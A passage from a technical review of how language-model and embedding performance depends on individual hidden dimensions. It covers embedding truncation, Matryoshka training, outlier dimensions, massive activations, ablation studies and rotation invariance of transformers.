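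Classification scores stayed high even when nearly all dimensions were removed. The encoder gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.3 with only 2 of its 3,584 dimensions, while the smaller E5-large averaged 75.7 with all 1,024. This is less surprising because four of the five classification tasks have just two labels. Clustering was somewhat more sensitive. With 128 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 lost 0.8 points and E5-large lost about 13. Scores for retrieval and sentence similarity declined faster, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points on retrieval with 512 dimensions.

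To explain the differences, Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different prompts and measured two properties. The first was intrinsic dimension, estimated from each text's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, then

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest in a quarter of cases. In ten dimensions, this happens about once in a thousand. We can therefore estimate the number of dimensions, d, from the observed ratios, even if the surface is curved or runs diagonally across the coordinates. The second property was isotropy, measured by IsoScore, which is near 1 when the embeddings vary equally in all directions and near 0 when they vary in only a few.

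| Prompt | gte-Qwen2: intrinsic dimension | gte-Qwen2: IsoScore | E5-Mistral: intrinsic dimension | E5-Mistral: IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 22.0 | 0.005 | 22.3 | 0.006 |
| Clustering | 10.8 | 0.006 | 13.0 | 0.006 |
| Search query | 31.9 | 0.078 | 51.4 | 0.076 |
| Search document | 35.9 | 0.081 | 36.7 | 0.033 |
| Sentence similarity | 38.5 | 0.078 | 34.1 | 0.044 |

Embeddings made with classification and clustering prompts had lower intrinsic dimensions and much lower IsoScores. More dimensions could also be removed for these tasks before performance dropped much. Tsukagoshi and Sasano infer that the embeddings for these tasks are more redundant.

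This conflicts with Takeshita and colleagues' conclusion that anisotropy and duplicated dimensions do not explain the small losses. Differences between the experiments could account for the disagreement. Changing the prompt altered gte-Qwen2's IsoScore about fifteenfold, whereas T5's stayed between roughly 0.07 and 0.08 under contrastive training. Takeshita and colleagues also analysed cuts of 50%, where nearly every embedding does well, so there is little variation to explain. Large differences in redundancy may affect performance only under deeper cuts.

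The June study's comparison is weakened because the task changes along with the prompt. Telling positive reviews from negative ones requires less detail than ranking similar documents, regardless of the embedding. Intrinsic dimension also puts the two easiest tasks in the wrong order, since clustering prompts have the lowest values but classification tolerates losing more dimensions. A fairer comparison would make embeddings with a classification prompt and with a search prompt, cut both to a few dimensions, and run the same classification task on each.

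### Training the first dimensions to work alone

Developers can also train an encoder so that its first dimensions are useful by themselves. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) introduced the method, named after Russian nesting dolls. Ordinary training applies a loss to the full embedding e. Matryoshka training applies it to several prefixes and adds up the results:

L = Σₘ cₘ · loss(e₁, …, eₘ)

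Here m might take the values 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, and cₘ is the weight for length m. The first 64 dimensions appear in every term, so training pushes the most widely useful information into them.

Matryoshka embeddings, which are trained to be shortened, still work well with far fewer dimensions. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), a model for finding program code kept 99.9% of its retrieval score with 256 of its 768 dimensions, 93.5% with 64 and 83.9% with 32. Ordinary embeddings also work well after many dimensions are removed, so the special training may not explain all of this.

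In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of encoders from BERT, RoBERTa and T5 models. The encoders in each pair differed only in whether they received Matryoshka training. When up to about 80% of the dimensions were removed, the encoders without Matryoshka training scored higher almost every time. Beyond that point, Matryoshka training helped increasingly. Eight publicly available encoders, four of each kind, showed a similar pattern, though they differ in many other ways. The paper calls its method "random truncation", but the method always removes the last dimensions. Given the 2025 results, this should matter little for ordinary encoders.

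A Matryoshka model's advantage over a standard model can be modest even when most of the embedding is removed. In an example from SBERT's *Matryoshka Embeddings*, a user guide for a text-embedding library, the Matryoshka model kept 98.4% of its performance at 8.3% of the full embedding size, and the standard model kept 96.5%.

For very short vectors, however, a dimension's position does matter in Matryoshka models. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (Kim and Joe, 2026) compared the first dimensions with random ones and with the last ones in three such models, checking how often a concept's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. The first dimensions did best in all three models, mostly at short lengths. Training can therefore concentrate information in chosen dimensions, but Nanda and colleagues found that random subsets still worked well in a Matryoshka-trained ResNet50 unless they were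 very small.

### Why ranking and classification can survive large cuts

Ranking two documents requires only the order of their scores. Let q be the query embedding, a and b the document embeddings, and tᵢ = qᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) dimension i's contribution to a's lead. The lead is G = Σtᵢ. If we keep each dimension with probability p and divide the result by p, the lead is still G on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is

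√[(1 − p)/p · Σtᵢ²]

If the documents are unrelated, the vectors have length 1 and the contributions are spread evenly over 768 dimensions, √Σtᵢ² is about √(2/768), or 0.05. A lead of 0.1 then changes sign about 2.5% of the time when we keep half the dimensions, and about 26% of the time when we keep a tenth. If a few dimensions supplied most of the lead, Σtᵢ² would be larger and randomly dropping half the dimensions would change the sign more often. Classification with two labels works the same way, with the classifier's weights in place of aᵢ − bᵢ. A classifier retrained on the remaining dimensions can also adjust its weights.

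Theory also suggests that search can work with relatively few dimensions. According to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margins between relevant and irrelevant documents grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection. Going from a million documents to a billion increases the logarithm by only 50%. This result is about ideal embeddings, so it doesn't guarantee that randomly chosen dimensions of a trained embedding will work.

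Averages can stay stable while individual texts change a lot. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) used PCA to cut MiniLM's embeddings of film-review sentences from 384 dimensions to 64. On average, a sentence kept only about half of its ten nearest neighbours, yet the labels predicted by a sentiment probe rarely changed. Search was affected more. On the scientific claims in SciFact, nDCG@10 fell by 0.034 with 128 dimensions, 0.105 with 64 and 0.192 with 32. Queries far from most documents lost more, but this pattern did not appear on a medical collection.

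Dropping dimensions may hurt performance most on rare topics. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) suggests that once an embedding covers the common features of text, extra dimensions mainly help with rare ones, which hardly affect average scores.

### Text generation after losing half the dimensions

Takeshita and colleagues also tested two text-generating models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They deleted either the first or the last half of the final hidden state, along with the matching part of the matrix that turns it into logits, without retraining the models.

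| Task | Llama: full | Llama: first half removed | Llama: last half removed | Qwen: full | Qwen: first half removed | Qwen: last half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.681 | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.07 | 50.12 | 50.07 | 50.07 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.764 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.766 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

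Qwen lost almost no accuracy on MMLU, and Llama kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution, both models failed almost completely.

The SQuAD v2 scores barely move, probably because the metric has a minimum score rather than because the models are robust. All four shortened versions scored exactly 50.07, which is what a system would score by always declining to answer, since 5,945 of the 11,873 test questions have no answer in the passage. The metric uses the best possible threshold for declining, so scores can't fall below that level. The shortened models may have lost all ability to answer. Takeshita and colleagues report that both models kept over 80% of their performance on three of six tasks, which were SQuAD v2, HellaSwag and MMLU. The published HellaSwag figures are identical to those for MMLU, which looks like a copying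 error, so MMLU is the only task where the models clearly tolerated shortening.

The contrast between MMLU and GSM8K may arise because errors accumulate over a long answer. The model answers an MMLU question with one choice among four options, but a GSM8K solution requires many successive choices from a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, and each chosen token affects the ones after it. If a solution takes 150 tokens and any wrong token ruins it, a 3% error rate per token would leave only about 1% of solutions intact (0.97¹⁵⁰), which is enough to lower Llama's score from 0.764 to about 0.01.

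Real models can sometimes recover from a wrong token, so the actual error rate may have been higher. Under the strict scoring, a model also fails if it reasons correctly but doesn't give its final answer in the set format. Measuring how often the shortened model picks the same next token as the original, given the same correct text so far, would show how much of the collapse comes from accumulated errors.

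## Are the important dimensions the ones with extreme values?

Random halves of an embedding perform about equally well, but a language model could still depend on a handful of exceptional dimensions. The likely candidates are dimensions with extremely large values. These might also explain concentrated attribution, because gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the dimension's value. Takeshita and colleagues found that removing such dimensions from text embeddings usually did no special harm, but disabling one or two in a language model can be disastrous. It is hard to tell whether the damage comes from losing information or from disrupting the rest of the computation.

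### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension has unusually large values or variance for most inputs. A massive activation is an even larger value in a fixed dimension, but it occurs only at a few tokens, usually the first token or a punctuation mark. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (another version of *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*), describe how the two differ:

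| | Outlier dimensions | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs affected | Most | A few specific tokens or positions |
| Size | On average at least 8 standard deviations above the mean | About 1,000 times the mean |
| Number | 4 to 38 in the last layer of the eight models tested | Usually four or fewer in the whole model |
| Layers | Most common in the last layer | Most prominent in the middle layers |

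Studies use different thresholds for extreme values. Macocco and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier if its median value across inputs is among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) requires a variance at least five times the average. For massive activations, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a 2024 test that requires a value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the layer's median. The paper adds that small models show the same pattern at lower values.

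### Disabling two of BERT's dimensions

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues noticed that a few of BERT's LayerNorm scales and shifts were far larger than the others, and that these were in the same dimensions in every layer. For one of these dimensions, they set the scale and shift to zero in every layer, which makes that dimension of each layer's output zero.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment and compared the outliers with random dimensions. In bert-base-uncased, the outliers are dimensions 308 and 381. Disabling both means changing a scale and a shift for each dimension in each of 12 layers, which is only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The table gives averages over five fine-tuned models.

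| Disabled after fine-tuning | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 56.9 | 89.0 |
| Two random dimensions | 84.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 56.4 | 88.9 |
| Dimension 308 | 81.4 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 47.3 | 56.9 |
| Dimension 381 | 73.2 | 80.3 | 87.9 | 33.8 | 78.1 |
| Both | 58.4 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 15.9 | 35.7 |

Disabling two random dimensions makes no difference, so the damage is specific to the outliers. On MNLI, disabling both outliers lowers the score by 26 points, while the drops from disabling each one alone add up to only 14. Each outlier may therefore partly compensate for the loss of the other.

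Not every dimension with extreme parameters has this effect, so these results don't show that extreme dimensions are important in general. Puccetti and colleagues therefore count a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it also does at least five times more harm to MNLI accuracy. In a BERT-base pretrained from a different random seed, two dimensions, 218 and 674, had extreme parameters. Disabling 218 clearly reduced accuracy from an early stage of pretraining, but disabling 674 alone did not.

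An outlier's effect also depends on where it is in the network. Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers at the same positions in BERT's input embedding layer and linear layers, but disabling those weights did not significantly change performance. This result is relevant to the concentrated gradients that Cheng and colleagues reported, because they measured those gradients at the input embeddings.

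### Dimensions that dominate similarity but not behaviour

Also in 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel asked in *All Bark and No Bite* whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also determine a model's predictions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum over dimensions, and dimension i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

They averaged this contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension supplied 88% of the average similarity, and in layer 11 of XLNet, one supplied over 99%. XLNet's dominant dimension had an average value of 180 in the last layer, while the other dimensions averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

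To measure each dimension's influence on predictions, they set it to zero in one layer at a time and calculated

I(i, ℓ) = average over inputs s of KL[P(s), Pᵢ,ℓ(s)]

Here P(s) is the model's original probability distribution over tokens, and Pᵢ,ℓ(s) is the distribution with dimension i of layer ℓ set to zero. The KL divergence is above zero whenever the predictions change, even if accuracy stays the same. Timkey and van Schijndel computed it for the last four layers from 10,000 distributions per model.

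In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate similarity hardly changed the predictions. This mismatch between similarity and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Outliers often had more influence than ordinary dimensions, but not in proportion to their share of the similarity.

A dimension with a value of 180 can have almost no influence on the output, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the last layer, the dimension adds 180 times an output weight to each token's logit. If that weight is 0.1 for every token, every logit rises by 18 and the probabilities stay the same.

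These results are compatible with the damage reported in *BERT Busters*. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a dimension in all 12 layers, so the effects could build up. The large drops in accuracy also came from BERT, the model with the smallest mismatch between similarity and influence.

### The link with word frequency

Puccetti and colleagues then looked for the origin of BERT's outliers. They found that the sizes of hidden-state values in dimensions 308 and 381 correlate with how often a token occurs in the pretraining data, far more than values in random dimensions do. For dimension 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also does the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but disabling the dimension does the most harm near the output, so correlation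 with frequency doesn't reliably indicate where a dimension matters.

The same dimensions affect attention. Many of BERT's attention heads attend mostly to punctuation or to the marker tokens at the start and end of the input. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled both outlier dimensions, this pattern disappeared from the example they plotted.

To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, they pretrained three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights. They trained the first on ordinary text with a separator token after each sentence, and disabling its worst outlier lowered its MNLI score by 12.7 points. For the second, they replaced half of the occurrences of frequent tokens with random rare ones, and disabling its worst outlier lowered its score by only 2.4 points.

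This suggests that uneven word frequency contributes to outliers, but scrambling the text also made the second model worse overall (76.8 against 79.6), which could explain part of the change. The third model's text contained only about a tenth as many separators, so its outlier should have mattered less if frequent separators cause the effect, but disabling it lowered performance by 31.8 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model relied more heavily on this outlier because it had no others.

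### Classifying texts with one threshold

The studies so far tested whether outliers are necessary. Rudman and colleagues tested whether one is sufficient. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two labels each, then found the dimension ρ with the largest variance in each model's sentence embeddings. They discarded the other dimensions and the trained classifier, and used a single threshold:

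predict label 1 if x_ρ > μ_ρ + ε, and label 0 otherwise

Here μ_ρ is the dimension's mean. They chose ε and the direction of the inequality on training data, then measured accuracy on separate validation data.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, one dimension | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 2.85% |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 6.12% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 | 7.48% |
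| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 11.44% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 | 12.58% |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 16.33% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 | 19.12% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 19.23% |

The losses are percentages of the full model's accuracy, not percentage points. GPT-2 kept nearly all of its accuracy with a single number per text. On SST-2, the film-review task, its accuracy fell from 91.77% to 91.69%.

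In BERT, the dimension with the largest variance did much worse, but other single dimensions did well. On QNLI, the largest outlier lost over 22% of the full accuracy, and the fifth largest lost 0.56%. So the label is available in a single dimension of BERT too, though not in the most extreme one. This fits Fukuhata and Kano's finding that many random pairs of dimensions from fine-tuned BERT give nearly the full score.

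When Rudman and colleagues repeated the test for every dimension, accuracy rose strongly with variance. Storing the label in a dimension itself adds variance, so this result does not have to mean that extreme dimensions are especially good places to store information. Suppose a dimension equals a·y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its variance is a² + 1 and its accuracy is Φ(a). Raising a from 0.5 to 2 raises the accuracy from 69% to 98% and the variance from 1.25 to 5. But fine-tuning cannot have created all the outliers this way, since GPT-2's top three were the same before and after it.

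The search for thresholds may also have favoured high-variance dimensions. Rudman and colleagues tried values of ε in steps of 0.5, which is under 1% of the standard deviation of GPT-2's largest outlier dimension (about 59) but 23% of that of BERT's (about 2.2). The steps are even coarser relative to the standard deviations of BERT's ordinary dimensions, so the search could more easily miss the best threshold for them.

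### The worst single dimension in larger models

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, report the most severe damage from removing a single dimension. They set each dimension to zero in turn at every layer after the input embeddings. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they ranked the dimensions by how much accuracy fell on 50 questions. Zeroing the top-ranked dimension lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points in Gemma-2-2B and 51.3 points in Qwen-3-8B.

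These averages overstate the damage, because Roh and colleagues used the same 50 questions to pick the most damaging of thousands of dimensions and to measure its effect. With only 50 questions, each answer changes the score by two points.

We can estimate the size of this effect for Gemma. Suppose that none of its 2,304 dimensions matters, and that masking any one of them turns an average of 0.3 right answers wrong and 0.3 wrong answers right. If these changes are independent, masking the worst dimension would still appear to lower accuracy by almost seven points. We assumed a rate of 0.3 because it roughly matches the result for the hundredth-worst dimension.

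| Rank by damage | Gemma-2-2B: loss in points | Gemma-2-2B: loss from chance alone | Qwen-3-8B: loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

In Gemma, the losses from the worst one or two dimensions are clearly larger than chance would produce, but the losses from the fifth rank down are about what we would expect by chance. In Qwen, the top two losses are far too large to be due to chance.

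#### Choosing dimensions by size instead

Roh and colleagues also ranked the dimensions without using accuracy, which avoids this problem. They took 50 other questions per subject, averaged each dimension's value over the tokens of each question, and then averaged the absolute values over questions and layers. When they masked the top-ranked dimension, accuracy on the original 50 questions fell by 11.4 points for Gemma and 37.6 for Qwen. Masking Qwen's second-ranked dimension lowered its accuracy even more, by 49.9 points.

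So a few dimensions with extreme values are necessary for these models to work normally. The effect of removing a dimension falls off quickly after the largest few. Removing the fifth-largest lowered Gemma's score by 3.4 points and Qwen's by only 0.2.

In Gemma, 89% of the dimensions that ranked among the ten most damaging were also among the 100 largest, which make up only 4% of the total. Size is therefore a good guide to which dimensions have big effects. Some of this overlap could still come from the selection problem. Zeroing a large value probably changes more answers in both directions, so a large dimension is more likely to rank in the worst ten by luck.

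The ranking also does not distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. A dimension with a value of 2,000 at one token and zero at 99 others has the same average as a dimension with a value of 20 at all 100 tokens.

Roh and colleagues interpret the dimensions as specialised for particular subjects. To check this, they masked dimensions of the same rank taken from a different, randomly chosen subject. At rank 5, this lowered Gemma's score by 1.9 points, compared with 3.4 when they masked the subject's own dimension. But the comparison starts at rank 3, so it leaves out the dimensions that lower scores most when masked. With its second-largest dimension masked, Qwen scored 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of knowledge about one subject.

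### What the extreme dimensions do

#### A constant push towards common words

Macocco and colleagues studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models, where they affect the output directly. They had each model predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Zeroing the outliers reduced accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B. The models also predicted a wider variety of tokens, with the number of different tokens rising from 7,504 to 11,116 in Pythia.

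Each logit can be divided into contributions from individual dimensions. A dimension's contribution is its value times the output weight that connects it to the token. When Pythia predicted a common word such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

This contribution hardly depends on the context. When Pythia correctly predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other dimensions outweighed them by adding more to "States". The outliers therefore act as a default guess that the next word is a common one. This guess is useful because "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

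Not every model works this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions add up to almost zero, and removing them costs at most 0.4 points. StableLM-12B loses 19 points, but it then predicts a smaller variety of tokens. Puccetti and colleagues found a different effect in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often when its outliers were disabled. The two studies use different models and define outliers differently, so a function found in one model may not carry over to another.

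#### A fixed reference point for attention

Massive activations affect predictions less directly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few dimensions at the first token. Later blocks pass these values along by addition, until one or more blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the values first appear in a single layer.

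Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first in the text. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, and over 98% produced massive activations in each of seven models. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, whatever text follows.

Normalisation then shrinks all but the few huge values in these tokens almost to zero. The huge values stay in nearly the same ratios across these tokens, so the next block receives almost the same vector each time. Sun and colleagues describe this as an implicit parameter, a constant that the model itself produces.

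Attention heads use this constant vector. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A fixed vector is suitable for absorbing unneeded attention because it is easy for a head to detect and carries little information about the text.

The massive dimensions that support attention to the first token are partly interchangeable. When McClendon and colleagues removed any one of the three main ones from a partly trained Pythia-410M, the share of attention going to the first token fell by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Across three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds, the top three massive dimensions had none in common. McClendon and colleagues also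 report that the training algorithm, AdamW, helps keep the values in these dimensions large.

#### One dimension that triggers the others

A dimension can cause massive activations without having one itself. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined the feedforward block where massive activations first appear. In Llama-3.2-1B, the block's normalised input at the first token had a value of about 8.8 in dimension 894, while all other dimensions were below 2 in size. The block's output had values of up to about 400, but in other dimensions.

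To test whether dimension 894 was the cause, Mao and colleagues fed random vectors to the block. Massive activations appeared in the output when they swapped the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they swapped it into dimension 0 or 1742. They report such a trigger dimension in all six models they examined.

The form of the block explains the amplification. Each internal unit j computes

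SiLU(gⱼ · h) × (uⱼ · h)

where h is the block's input, gⱼ and uⱼ are learned weight vectors, and SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. Suppose one entry of h has a large value x, and its weight in gⱼ is positive. Both factors then grow in proportion to x, so their product grows with x². Doubling the entry roughly quadruples the unit's output. In Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all of the response to dimension 894 comes through a single unit, whose output weights are themselves concentrated in a few dimensions.

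Sun and colleagues had also derived a quadratic effect, but they assumed that SiLU(z) ≈ z for the relevant inputs. Mao and colleagues found that this assumption holds approximately in only one of their six models.

### Why zeroing a dimension can do harm without removing information

Suppose a vector has 767 values of size 1 and one value of 30. Its root mean square is √[(767 + 900)/768] ≈ 1.47, so RMSNorm scales each value of size 1 down to about 0.68. If we set the large value to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1, and the other 767 values enter the next block at about 1.00. They are about 47% larger than before, although we changed only one dimension. Inputs of this size did not occur in training, so the model's accuracy may fall even if the large value was 30 for every text and contained no information.

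Massive activations have a much stronger effect of this kind. With one value of 2,000 and 4,095 values of size 1, the root mean square is about 31, and zeroing the large value makes the others about 31 times larger after normalization.

Zeroing can also disrupt attention. Suppose a head gives the first token an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens a score of 0. Softmax gives the first token 94% of the weight and the other nine 6% combined. If the first token loses its distinctive vector and its score drops to 0, the other nine get 90% of the weight. The head now adds about 16 times as much of their content, most of it irrelevant.

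Whether rescaling occurs depends on where the researchers zero the values. Macocco and colleagues zeroed values that feed directly into the output weights, so no later normalisation could enlarge the others. The damage they found therefore comes from losing the push towards common words. In BERT, setting a dimension's LayerNorm scale and shift to zero removes it after that LayerNorm has done its division, but the next LayerNorm rescales the remaining dimensions. Roh and colleagues zeroed hidden states throughout the network, which can both rescale the other dimensions and disrupt attention.

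Several results suggest that much of the damage has little to do with task information. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT recovered fully if they removed its outliers before fine-tuning, so the remaining dimensions must be enough to learn the tasks. Shi and colleagues masked dimensions with large RMSNorm scales in the normalised input to attention. This slightly raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy without further training, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU.

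Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on massive activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, using different normalisation methods. Adding a second RMSNorm after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks were nearly as common as before. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that acts on each dimension separately cut the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. A model can therefore learn to work without massive activations, although removing them after training can ruin its performance.

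Replacing an extreme value with the dimension's mean instead of zero would distinguish between these explanations. For a dimension that is always near 30, this would preserve the scale of the other dimensions and any constant effect on the output, and remove only what varies between texts. The main ablation experiments described above all used zero.

### Do extreme values get high gradient scores?

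Macocco and colleagues measured how much outlier dimensions, which have extreme values, contribute to the logits at the last layer. These contributions are gradient-times-input scores, because a logit is a linear function of the values that enter the output weights. In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 (0.7%) supply about half of the score for common words. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' scores nearly cancel each other out.

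Gradients alone show the opposite relationship, tending to be smaller at tokens with larger values. McClendon and colleagues removed large dimensions one at a time from the first token in a model with 51 million parameters. The length of the gradient vector at that token stayed inversely proportional to the token's root mean square, as the normalisation formula predicts.

The zero-sum rule for normalised vectors helps predict how a single dimension with an extreme value will score. Take the vector with one value of 2,000 and 4,095 values of size 1, and suppose the output depends on it only through RMSNorm. The gradient-times-input scores add up to zero, so the large dimension's score is minus the sum of the others. If the other scores are equal in size with random signs, their sum is typically about √4,095 ≈ 64 times the size of one of them. The large dimension then ranks first by gradient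 times input, but has only about 1.5% of the total absolute score. Its gradient is its score divided by 2,000, which is about 3% of the size of an ordinary dimension's gradient. A ranking by gradient size would therefore put it near the bottom, even though setting it to zero would greatly change the whole normalised vector.

No one has measured this link at BERT's input embeddings, where Cheng and colleagues found concentrated gradients. Their classifiers and the BERT model that Puccetti and colleagues tested both started from bert-base-uncased, so we can compare the dimension numbers. Cheng and colleagues published the top three dimensions for each of four datasets. Those lists include nine different dimensions, but neither 308 nor 381. Both could still be among the roughly 80 dimensions that recurred in each dataset, since they did not publish the full lists.

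Other studies measured importance differently. Rudman and colleagues compared each dimension's variance with its accuracy on its own, and Roh and colleagues compared each dimension's size with the damage from masking it. Neither study computed gradients. To fill this gap, someone could fine-tune BERT on the sentiment data, record each dimension's value, gradient and gradient times input at every layer, and check where dimensions 308 and 381 rank.

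## Does the concentration depend on the choice of coordinate axes?

A hidden dimension is one coordinate of a vector, so its score depends on where the coordinate axes point. For example, suppose a vector is (3, 0) and the output is its dot product with the weights (1, 0). The output is 3, and gradient times input gives the scores (3, 0), with all the attribution in dimension 1. Rotating both the vector and the weights by 45 degrees turns them into (2.12, 2.12) and (0.71, 0.71). The output is still 3, but the scores are now (1.5, 1.5). The participation ratio has doubled from 1 to 2, although the computation is the same.

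The same happens in any number of dimensions. Let Q be a rotation matrix, x the vector and g the gradient. Rotating the axes turns x into Qx and g into Qg, and since QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

(Qg) · (Qx) = gᵀQᵀQx = g · x

Changing the axes therefore changes how the total of the gradient-times-input scores is divided among the dimensions, but not the total itself. Word scores computed as the dot product of gradient and embedding, or as the L2 norm of the gradient, also stay the same. Scores computed as the L1 norm of the gradient, or as the L1 or L2 norm of gradient times input, change with the axes.

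A random rotation turns any single gradient vector to a random direction, so even a gradient with all its weight in one dimension would end up near the Gaussian chance level, where the top 100 of 768 dimensions hold about 51% of the sum of squares.

### Rotating a whole transformer

We can rotate the input of any function if we also add a step that undoes the rotation. A transformer doesn't need the extra step, because its existing weights can absorb it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for transformers that use RMSNorm. For hidden vectors h, the changes are:

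1. Replace every input embedding e with Qe.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads a hidden vector with WQᵀ, so that it computes WQᵀQh = Wh, as before. This includes the final matrix that produces the logits.
3. Replace every matrix W that writes to the hidden vector with QW, and every bias b it adds with Qb.

RMSNorm divides the hidden vector by its root mean square, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the division does not affect the argument. RMSNorm's learned scales would break the argument unless they are first folded into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the hidden vector.

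Folding BERT's learned scales into the next matrix isn't enough, because BERT normalises after each addition, so the scales also act on the vector that passes to later layers. In rotated axes, each list of 768 scales becomes a full 768 × 768 matrix. The network still computes the same function, but it no longer has BERT's standard form.

The invariance holds in practice too. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated a trained model with 200 million parameters and a single normalisation scale per layer. The rotation changed the model's test loss, which was about 3.02, by far less than the difference between two training seeds.

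Engineers rely on the same fact to shrink models. *SliceGPT* rotates the hidden vectors onto their principal components and deletes the directions with the least variance. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, which kept 99% of its accuracy on zero-shot tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a rotation that mixes all the dimensions to store weights and activations in 4 bits. Extreme values make such coarse rounding inaccurate, and the rotation spreads them out. For example, a value of 30 in one of 768 dimensions contributes only about 1.1 to each dimension after the rotation. *DartQuant* (2025) uses the same invariance for rounding, and *La RoSA* (2025) uses it to make more activations zero.

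After such a rotation, the model has no outlier dimensions, but it computes the same function and still depends on the directions of the original ones. Zeroing the component along one of those directions would do the same damage as zeroing the corresponding dimension did in the original model, while zeroing any single new coordinate would do much less.

### Why training can single out the axes

The axes in a trained model are not arbitrary, because randomly rotating its hidden vectors changes the distribution of their values. Elhage and colleagues tested this using kurtosis, which should be 3, the value for a Gaussian, if features point in random directions. The hidden vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, and rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

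They then looked for the cause. Outliers persisted when they removed LayerNorm's mean subtraction and its separate scale for each dimension. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the hidden vector and the blocks, to test whether rounding errors favour the standard axes. These models learned just as well, and the kurtosis of their hidden vectors was close to 3, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models.

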